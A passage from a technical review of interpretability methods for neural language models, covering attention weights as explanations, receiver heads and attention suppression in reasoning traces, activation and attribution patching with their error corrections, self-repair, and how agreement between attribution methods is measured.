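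They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but a very different set that emphasised "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many inputs, but not all. When a model correctly detected diabetes in a hospital record, for instance, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

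Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. A trained component computes the weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, and a classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

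Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the models needed attention at all. On news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.964 for a model with learned attention. Because the weights made so little difference, this task was a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On some diabetes records, the attention weights varied so much among these models that the large changes found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

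Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This is a stricter test because one set of parameters has to produce the alternative weights for every input. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.905, matching the original, while its attention weights were almost as far from the original's as the distance measure allows. Alternative weights were therefore possible even under conditions that Wiegreffe and Pinter considered fair.

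However, those alternative weights were less useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a simple model that processes each word in isolation to use each set of weights. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights clearly pick out informative words, but this doesn't establish that the original model relied on those words, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still provide a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account of a prediction.

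Later reviews mostly repeat this caution. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) covers both papers and advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, though it describes the weights as useful for finding models that focus on the wrong data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) presents Jain and Wallace's tests as a reason to check attention weights against a model's behaviour before using them as explanations.

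Neither paper's experiments settle the question for today's language models, which have many layers and hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and where mixing between positions is at least as much of a problem. More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model instructed not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. The paper describes attention as a signal of where information is routed, which doesn't show how the model uses that information. But these figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in a few specialised ones.

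### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues look for specialised heads of this kind in reasoning traces. They suggest that important sentences may attract attention from much later text, and that some heads may track those sentences consistently. Their method has four steps:

1. For each head, average the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences. This produces a matrix whose rows are the attending sentences and whose columns are the sentences that receive attention.
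2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from sentences at least four places later. Excluding nearby sentences removes much of the attention that any sentence receives from the text just after it.
3. Compute the kurtosis of each head's sentence scores, and average it over traces. Heads with the highest kurtosis are the receiver heads.
4. Score each sentence by its average attention from the top receiver heads, usually 16 of the model's 1,920.

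Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution. For scores vⱼ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of ((vⱼ − μ)/σ)⁴. If a head gave one sentence out of 100 a score of 1 and the rest 0, the kurtosis would be about 98. If it gave half of them 1 and half 0, the kurtosis would be 1. A high value therefore identifies a head that concentrates on a few sentences, but it doesn't show that those sentences affect the answer.

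Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads are a stable feature of the model by splitting the problems into two halves and computing every head's kurtosis in each. The two sets of values correlated at 0.67, so heads that concentrate their attention on some problems tend to do so on others. The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. However, randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

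Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make plans, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations. The same three types scored highest in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For that model, Bogdan and colleagues averaged over 64 heads instead of 16 because this made the differences clearer. Choosing the number after seeing the results makes the replication somewhat less convincing.

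Bogdan and colleagues also compared the main reasoning model with the base version of Qwen-14B on the same traces. The highest-scoring sentences received about 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the reasoning model as in the base model, which could mean that training for reasoning sharpened these heads. But this difference did not appear with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and they call the conclusion tenuous.

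A sentence's position also affects its score. The attention weights from any token add up to 1, so text late in a trace spreads its attention over more earlier sentences. This lowers the scores of late sentences most, because only late text can attend to them. But heads also tend to attend more to recent text, and all the text after a late sentence is close to it, which raises its score. These two effects need not cancel out. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their results, but they did not correct for it beyond excluding nearby sentences.

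### Testing whether receiver heads matter

Receiver-head scores correlate only modestly with measures that change the text or the model's attention. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also tested the heads by ablation, removing their contribution to the model. They ran the model 16 times on each of 32 mathematics problems. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from each layer, chosen at random where possible. Matching by layer matters because this model's receiver heads are concentrated in late layers, where removing any heads might have a distinctive effect.

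| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference to accuracy. With 512 heads removed, the accuracy gap between removing receiver heads and removing control heads was statistically significant (p = 0.02). A similar gap remained when Bogdan and colleagues excluded responses that failed to reach an answer within the token limit, so unfinished reasoning doesn't fully explain the result.

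The test gives limited support to the sentence scores. Removing 512 control heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, and removing receiver heads instead lowered it by only 9.6 points more. The 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's heads, while the scores usually come from the top 16. Even a large effect from removing those 16 would show only that the heads matter for solving problems, not that the sentences they attend to most are responsible for the answer.

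Some researchers nonetheless use the attention score alone to identify important sentences. Bogdan and colleagues introduced the term "thought anchors" for sentences that strongly influence later reasoning, and supported the idea with resampling and attention suppression as well as receiver heads. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) labels the ten sentences with the highest receiver-head scores in a trace as its thought anchors. The researchers want to delete such sentences from published traces so that other developers can't easily train a "student" model to imitate the original. Their deletion procedure ranks sentences first by type, such as planning or expressing uncertainty, and only then by attention score, so its effect on the student doesn't show that the score alone identifies important sentences.

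Hartman and colleagues also compared how the original model and a student, Llama-3.2-3B, ranked the sentences in the same mathematics traces, using each model's own receiver heads. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 after the student was trained on the original's traces. Hartman and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign that the student inherits the thought anchors. But the correlation was already high before this training, so much of the ranking may reflect features of the text, such as a sentence's position, that affect attention in both models.

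## Causal attribution by changing internal states

Attention weights show where a head attends, but not what the model would predict if it could not attend there. Attention suppression tests this by blocking attention to one sentence from all the text after it. Activation patching tests a component of the network by copying its activation from one run of the model into another.

### Attention suppression

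Bogdan and colleagues use attention suppression to find which earlier sentences of a reasoning trace each later sentence depends on. The words of the trace stay fixed throughout:

1. Run the model over the finished trace and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Choose a sentence, block all attention to it from later tokens in every layer and head, and run the model over the same text again.
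3. For each later token, compute the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the block.
4. Take the logarithm of each divergence and average the logarithms over the tokens of each later sentence.

A single run with one sentence blocked gives that sentence's score for every later sentence, so a trace of 144 sentences takes 145 runs, far less computation than resampling. Averaging the logarithms of the token divergences keeps a single token from dominating the score. If a sentence has two tokens with divergences of 0.01 and 1, their ordinary average is about 0.5, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a divergence of 0.1.

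To block attention to a sentence, the software sets its raw attention scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The weights must still add up to 1, so the remaining ones grow in proportion, as Wei and colleagues describe for a related method. If a head gives three sentences weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence therefore reflects both the loss of information from the blocked sentence and the amplification of information from the others.

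Bogdan and colleagues present these scores as direct effects, in contrast to resampling, which measures a sentence's total effect. However, the scores also include some indirect effects. Suppose sentence 5 influences the activations at sentence 8, and those influence the predictions at sentence 12. Hiding sentence 5 from all later tokens also removes its influence on the activations at sentence 8, so the score for sentence 12 includes this indirect effect. Because the text is fixed, the score leaves out only the influence that passes through the wording of the sentences in between.

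Other versions of the block leave more routes open. *CASE* (2026), a paper on making written reasoning more faithful, analyses a block that stops only the answer tokens from attending to the instruction. The answer can still depend on the instruction through the activations at the reasoning tokens. Wei and colleagues remove a sentence's contribution to the attention sum but leave the key and value vectors of later sentences unchanged, so any information from the removed sentence that is already in those vectors remains. They describe this as an approximation that neglects second-order effects.

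Bogdan and colleagues state two assumptions behind their method. The first is that token logits accurately capture a sentence's meaning. This can fail if blocking attention merely shifts probability from "so" to "therefore", which raises the KL divergence without changing the meaning. The second is that suppressing attention doesn't cause problematic off-distribution behaviour. They acknowledge that the method in effect makes the model process off-distribution information, since a model in normal use can attend to every sentence in its text. They therefore compared the scores with those from resampling, which needs neither assumption, and found a modest positive correlation.

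A sentence's position can also affect its score. *OBC-Prune* (2026) uses attention suppression to weight sentences when shrinking a reasoning model. It averages the KL divergence over all later tokens, then subtracts the average score of the preceding sentences to remove the advantage that early sentences have from influencing more text. But the first sentence has no predecessors, so it keeps its full score. If every sentence scored 0.2 before the correction, the first would still score 0.2 and the others would score zero.

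### Activation patching with two prompts

A researcher can find which components matter by comparing two runs of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". This clean prompt is paired with a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in", whose answer is "Paris". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved value. The rest of the second run continues as usual from the altered state.

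Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. The researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, and the difference rises from −4 to 2. The patch has restored

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

of the gap between the two prompts. Repeating this for every component of interest gives each of them a score.

The corrupted prompt determines what the scores describe. Pairing the English prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language of the text. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would show where it determines whether the answer should be a city or a country. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, however important they are. For instance, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden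 would miss a component that recognises political leaders. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier findings that different corrupted prompts for the same task lead to different circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The paper proposes a method that compares gradients across paraphrases and needs no corrupted prompt.

### Restoring a clean state or inserting a corrupted one

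Researchers can patch in either direction. In denoising, they copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, they copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that these tests can pick out different components. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. C needs both A and B in one circuit, while either is enough in the other.

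| Circuit | Components found by denoising | Components found by noising |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs A or B | A, B and C | C |

If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone has no effect in a circuit where B is enough to produce C. The two redundant sentences about the Tuesday meeting behave like this second circuit.

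Sufficiency also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. Its clean activation is sufficient because it already reflects the information the head copied, but the model still needs the head to produce that activation.

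Patching one activation changes everything that later layers compute from it, so the score measures its total effect. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen later component, which isolates a direct connection. Unlike ordinary patching, it can distinguish a component that affects the output only through a second component from one that affects the output directly while the second adjusts the strength of the signal.

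A researcher can also ablate a component without a second prompt by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because it controls what changes and tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, also treats zero ablation as inherently off-distribution. It uses noising by default, with the response people preferred as the clean text and the rejected one as the corrupted text.

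### Attribution patching

Each patch needs its own forward pass, so patching small components takes a lot of compute because there are so many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the difference between the activation the researcher would copy in and the existing one. Exact patching measures

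Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If M were a straight line between the two points, the slope at a would be enough to calculate the change:

Δ̂ = Σₖ δₖ · ∂M/∂aₖ

This is the equation behind gradient times input, but the baseline is an activation from another prompt instead of zero. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the slopes.

The linear estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the slope along the rest of the path. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions in the clean run, and the raw score for one is 6 higher than for the other. Softmax gives that position a weight of about 0.998, and the slope of the weight is only about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the raw score by 8, the weight falls by 0.88 to 0.12, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02. The estimate is too small because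 the softmax is saturated in the clean run, where small changes in the score barely affect the weight. The same problem occurs when a patch raises a small attention weight α. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that the weight becomes large only after its raw score has changed by about log(1/α).

Kramár and colleagues found many such errors in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, especially for the query and key vectors that determine attention. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses the linear approximation only for the later steps. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes.

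Kramár and colleagues also found errors where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% would give −4.95 and a total of 0.05, a tenth of the true value. To expose such cases, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for every layer. The evidence that cancellation caused the errors is mixed. Of three neurons whose scores improved most, two had direct effects more than five times as large as their total effects, but the third had no direct effect.

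Researchers can use attribution patching to choose a shortlist of components and then patch those exactly. This removes components that the approximation overrated, but it doesn't find the ones that the approximation missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which lets them put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

### Diagnosing and correcting the approximation

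A general correction adds the curvature that the straight line leaves out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which record how the slopes themselves change. For a measure M(a) = a² and a patch from 1 to 3, the true change is 8 and the linear estimate is 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate exact. Real networks also leave a remainder. Computing the correction doesn't require the whole matrix, only its product with δ, which takes one additional backward pass.

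Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. In the example the score is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged every estimate with a score above 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the curvature of the patched component's function. The two kinds of curvature had a correlation of only 0.04, and a correction based on the component's own curvature increased the error to over 750%. They conclude that earlier local fixes, including the one by Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. But they left Kramár and colleagues' method out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail, so they have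 not directly shown that their own method is better.

They tested the correction on factual prompts and on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should choose "Mary". The errors below are averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the change into five smaller ones and corrects each.

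| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On Pythia-410M, the patches moved the activations so far that a single correction overshot. The error on factual prompts is more worrying, because most of it remained even with five steps. Where the correction works, it can change which components a researcher notices. For example, one GPT-2 head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

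*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes patching a few components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the rest. In an example with GPT-2, a few components accounted for most of the error, and each component's error was consistent across prompts for the same task. The corrections are therefore specific to a task, unlike those calculated from curvature.

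Relevance patching replaces the gradient used in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, instead of adding a correction. It needs about the same amount of computation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts about names. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

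Gains were smaller for the outputs of attention heads. This may be partly because the method, unlike AttnLRP, treats attention weights as constants. A researcher must also choose suitable rules for each kind of model. Zhang and Wang omitted relevance patching from their comparison too, so it is unclear which correction works better.

### Two robot-control models

Good results on one model are weak evidence that the approximation will work on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studies π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both pair a language model that can process images with a separate module that generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the whole text. They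 then used the approximation to estimate how patching each layer of the movement module affected the error in the predicted movement, and repeated some of the measurements with exact patching.

For GR00T N1.7, attribution patching and exact patching ranked the effects almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.097 and not statistically significant (p = 0.448). The clearest failures were for changes of direction, where attribution patching predicted larger positive effects than for any other kind of change, but exact patching found negative effects. Excluding changes of direction raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which was still not significant (p = 0.067). The Pearson correlation, which also reflects the sizes of the effects, stayed near 0.1.

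Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that changes of direction may push π0.5 past a threshold or into saturation, but did not test this. The two models differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. A researcher who uses attribution patching on a new model should therefore run exact patching on a sample of components, including some with low estimated scores, before relying on the ranking.

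### Compensation by other components

Even exact interventions can be misleading, because the rest of the network responds to them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged this compensation. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the logit of the most likely token.

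Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from that work that backups restore about 0.7 of the lost effect. If a head directly adds 1 to a logit in the normal run, removing it would then lower the logit by only 0.3 in total. A researcher who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know this total effect, and one who wants to know how the model produced a particular output also needs the direct contribution.

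When a component is removed, other components can compensate by varying amounts, so no fixed factor converts the effect of removing it into its original contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using text typical of their training data. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They identified two causes, neither of which requires a dedicated backup that does the head's job. Removing a head can change the scaling factor in the final normalisation layer, which amplifies what the other components contribute. Small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output can also stop doing so once that output is gone.

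The size of the intervention may also matter. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value in an ablation as a dose and measures how the effect of one part of the network varies with the dose given to another. Setting an activation to zero or to its dataset average can give a dose outside the range that normal inputs produce. If other parts of the network compensate after such an ablation, they are partly responding to an unusual state.

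Patching several components together can reveal redundancy that single patches miss. However, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n components requires interventions on all 2ⁿ subsets. Like computing exact Shapley values, this is impractical because the number of subsets grows exponentially. They instead train a ranking so that keeping the top k components and patching the rest preserves the model's behaviour for many values of k. This scores a component by its value within a group, which can differ greatly from its effect when patched alone.

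### Pathways that normal inputs leave idle

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a small network. A version with simple numbers has an input x and three hidden units:

- Unit 1 equals x but has no connection to the output.
- Unit 2 is always zero but connects to the output with a weight of 2.
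- Unit 3 equals x and connects to the output with a weight of 1.

In normal use, the output comes entirely from unit 3 and equals x. For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher suspects that the sum of units 1 and 2 carries the information, and patches along that direction by adding 2 to each unit, which raises their sum from 1 to 5. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch worked by making unit 2 nonzero, which no real input does, even though the result seems to confirm the hypothesis.

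The paper recommends removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching along what remains. In the example, only unit 2 remains. Unit 2 is zero in both runs, so the patch changes nothing, which shows that the earlier effect was an illusion. If the effect had survived, it would have been evidence that the direction was real. Researchers can also test for the problem in models with planted pathways.

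Replacing the whole state avoids this particular error, since copying (5, 0, 5) leaves unit 2 at zero. The error can occur when researchers patch selected directions, especially those they have trained to produce a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that whole-state patching kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. The effect of a trained direction outside its intended route ran largely through the attention weights at the position where the model makes its prediction.

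Even when researchers patch a whole state, the clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns of this problem and recommends combining patching with ablation and new families of prompts. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. If an unrelated activation restores the answer just as well, the original result provides little evidence about the component being tested.

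## How agreement between methods is measured

Researchers often report a single number for how closely two attribution methods agree on the same output. But the same two rankings can agree by one measure and disagree by another, and the number means little unless the reader knows how closely two unrelated rankings would match.

### Four measures on one example

Spearman correlation uses the whole ranking. If n units have no ties and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of unit i, then

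ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Overlap measures consider only the units near the top. Let A and B be the sets of the k highest-scoring units under two methods:

top-k overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Top-k overlap is the share of one list that also appears in the other. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared units by the number that appear in either list, so it is lower whenever the lists partly match. If two top-three lists share two units, the top-k overlap is 0.67 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.5.

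Cohen's kappa compares labels, such as "important" and "unimportant", and allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of units that both methods give the same label, and pₑ is the share expected if the methods assigned labels independently.

Suppose three methods rank the ten sentences of a short trace from most to least important:

- Method 1: A B C D E F G H I J
- Method 2: D E F A B C G H I J
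- Method 3: A B C J I H G F E D

| Measure | Methods 1 and 2 | Methods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top three | 0 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa for the top three | −0.43 | 1 |

To calculate kappa, we label each method's top three sentences important and the rest unimportant. Methods 1 and 2 have the same label only for sentences G to J, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.4. If the labels were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.4 − 0.58) / 0.42, or −0.43.

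Method 2 is closer to method 1 by Spearman correlation, but method 3 is closer by the other measures. Counting the top six sentences instead of the top three reverses the overlap result, because methods 1 and 2 share all six and methods 1 and 3 share only three. A researcher who chooses the cut-off k after seeing the rankings can therefore choose which method appears closer. Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off by averaging the overlap at every depth, with more weight on the top of the lists.

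Overlap also needs a chance baseline. Two random sets of k units out of n have an average top-k overlap of k/n, which is 0.3 for three sentences out of ten but 0.005 for ten attention heads out of 1,920. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability that random sets share a given number of units. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) uses it to test whether a model's most important heads stay the same after instruction tuning. For a Llama model, the Jaccard overlap between the top ten heads before and after tuning was 0.82, which random sets would almost never reach.

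A large overlap between two methods can be uninformative if one is used to choose the candidates for the other. If a researcher uses one score to select 20 heads and ablates only those, the ablation results cannot reveal an important head outside that set. For this reason, *Rewired or Gated?* does not count some of its own overlaps as independent evidence.

Pooling scores across test cases can also change the measured agreement. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares methods that score training examples, calculates each measure separately for every test case and then averages the results. If two methods both gave high scores to every sentence in short traces and low scores to every sentence in long ones, their scores pooled across traces would correlate even if the methods ranked the sentences within each trace in unrelated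 orders.

### Bringing scores to the same unit

Gradients give a score for each token and resampling gives one for each sentence, so a researcher has to combine each sentence's token scores into one score before comparing the two methods. If a 20-token sentence has a score of 0.1 on each token and a 4-token sentence has 0.3 on each, the long sentence ranks first by sum (2 to 1.2), but the short one ranks first by average (0.3 to 0.1).

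Summing word scores to get a sentence score suits methods such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the total change in the output. It suits deletion less well, because the words in a sentence can be redundant, so each may score near zero even when deleting the whole sentence changes the answer. It is better to delete the sentence as a unit. Scores for attention heads cannot be converted into sentence scores, because they contain no information about which sentence each head used.

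Signs also need care when scores are summed, because scores of 0.5 and −0.5 on two tokens sum to 0, while their magnitudes sum to 1. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of how to explain a language model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, sums the magnitudes within the question and within each answer option, then expresses each sum as a share of the total. These shares make the sections comparable but don't show whether each section raised or lowered the result.

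Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same units before interpreting any disagreement. AttriCoT and attention suppression can both score the effect of one sentence on another, but Wei and colleagues explain that they measure different outputs. AttriCoT tracks the probability of the later sentence that the model wrote, while suppression tracks the change in the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written there.

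### An early study of disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they counted as disagreement between explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

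Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the same as top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only shared features that have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two are Spearman correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Unrelated rankings would score about 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement and about 0 on Spearman correlation.

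They applied these measures to six methods: LIME, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). The data included records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 1,000 loan applications with 20 features each, news articles and photographs. The text model was a recurrent network, so the results are evidence about older classifiers, not today's language models.

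On the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several individual predictions. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. The methods within each pair use closely related formulas, which accounts for part of their agreement.

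The feature agreement scores on these records are inflated because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

Disagreement was greater on the news articles, where Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Plain gradients and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above the 0.25 expected by chance. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But rank agreement is a harsh measure. If one method adds a word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down a place and the score falls to zero.

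The results for photographs suggest that agreement between methods depends partly on the unit they score. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. However, the two comparisons involve different methods, so the unit may not account for the whole difference.

In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the defendants' records. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers had chosen pairs with varying levels of agreement, so this figure does not estimate how often disagreement occurs. In 86% of responses, participants either resolved the disagreement with an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

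### Correlations on reasoning traces

Bogdan and colleagues compared their three methods on the same 20 reasoning traces. They calculated a Spearman correlation for each trace and averaged the results:

| Methods compared | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and attention suppression | 0.19 |
| Attention suppression and resampling | 0.20 |
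| Attention suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The comparisons with receiver heads use one score per sentence. For resampling and suppression, Bogdan and colleagues calculated this score by averaging a sentence's effects on sentences more than four places later. They first took the absolute value of each resampling effect, so making a later check less likely counted as much as making it more likely by the same amount. The resampling score therefore measures influence on later sentences, not on the final answer. The comparison between suppression and resampling uses one score for each pair of sentences.

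The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of 20 traces for receiver heads and in 19 of 20 for suppression. This would be very unlikely if positive and negative correlations were equally likely, although the traces come from only ten problems and so are not fully independent. The agreement is still weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.20 means the two methods put about 57% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated scores.

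### How much noise can explain

Bogdan and colleagues attribute the low correlations to noise and to differences in what the methods target. The effect of noise can be estimated from each method's reliability, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same scores. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, then

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

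Suppose that resampling has a reliability of 0.5 and suppression 0.8. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.20 by the square root of their product, about 0.63, gives a corrected correlation of 0.32. This correction is only approximate for rank correlations, but the example shows that underlying agreement can be weak even when the measurements are noisy. For noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 1 to 0.20, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be 0.04.

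The correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problems describes the receiver heads, not how consistently a method ranks the sentences within one trace. To measure that consistency for resampling, a researcher could divide the 100 rollouts at each point into two halves, score every sentence separately with each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the halves correlated at 0.5, the reliability of scores from all 100 rollouts would be 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

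Resampling is probably quite noisy for individual pairs of sentences. If a later sentence appears in 30% of rollouts whether or not an earlier one is present, the measured difference in its frequency between two groups of 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.065. In the trace about counting digits in page numbers, Bogdan and colleagues report that one planning sentence raised the probability of a later doubt by 0.06, which is smaller than this standard error, so many weak links of this kind could be noise.

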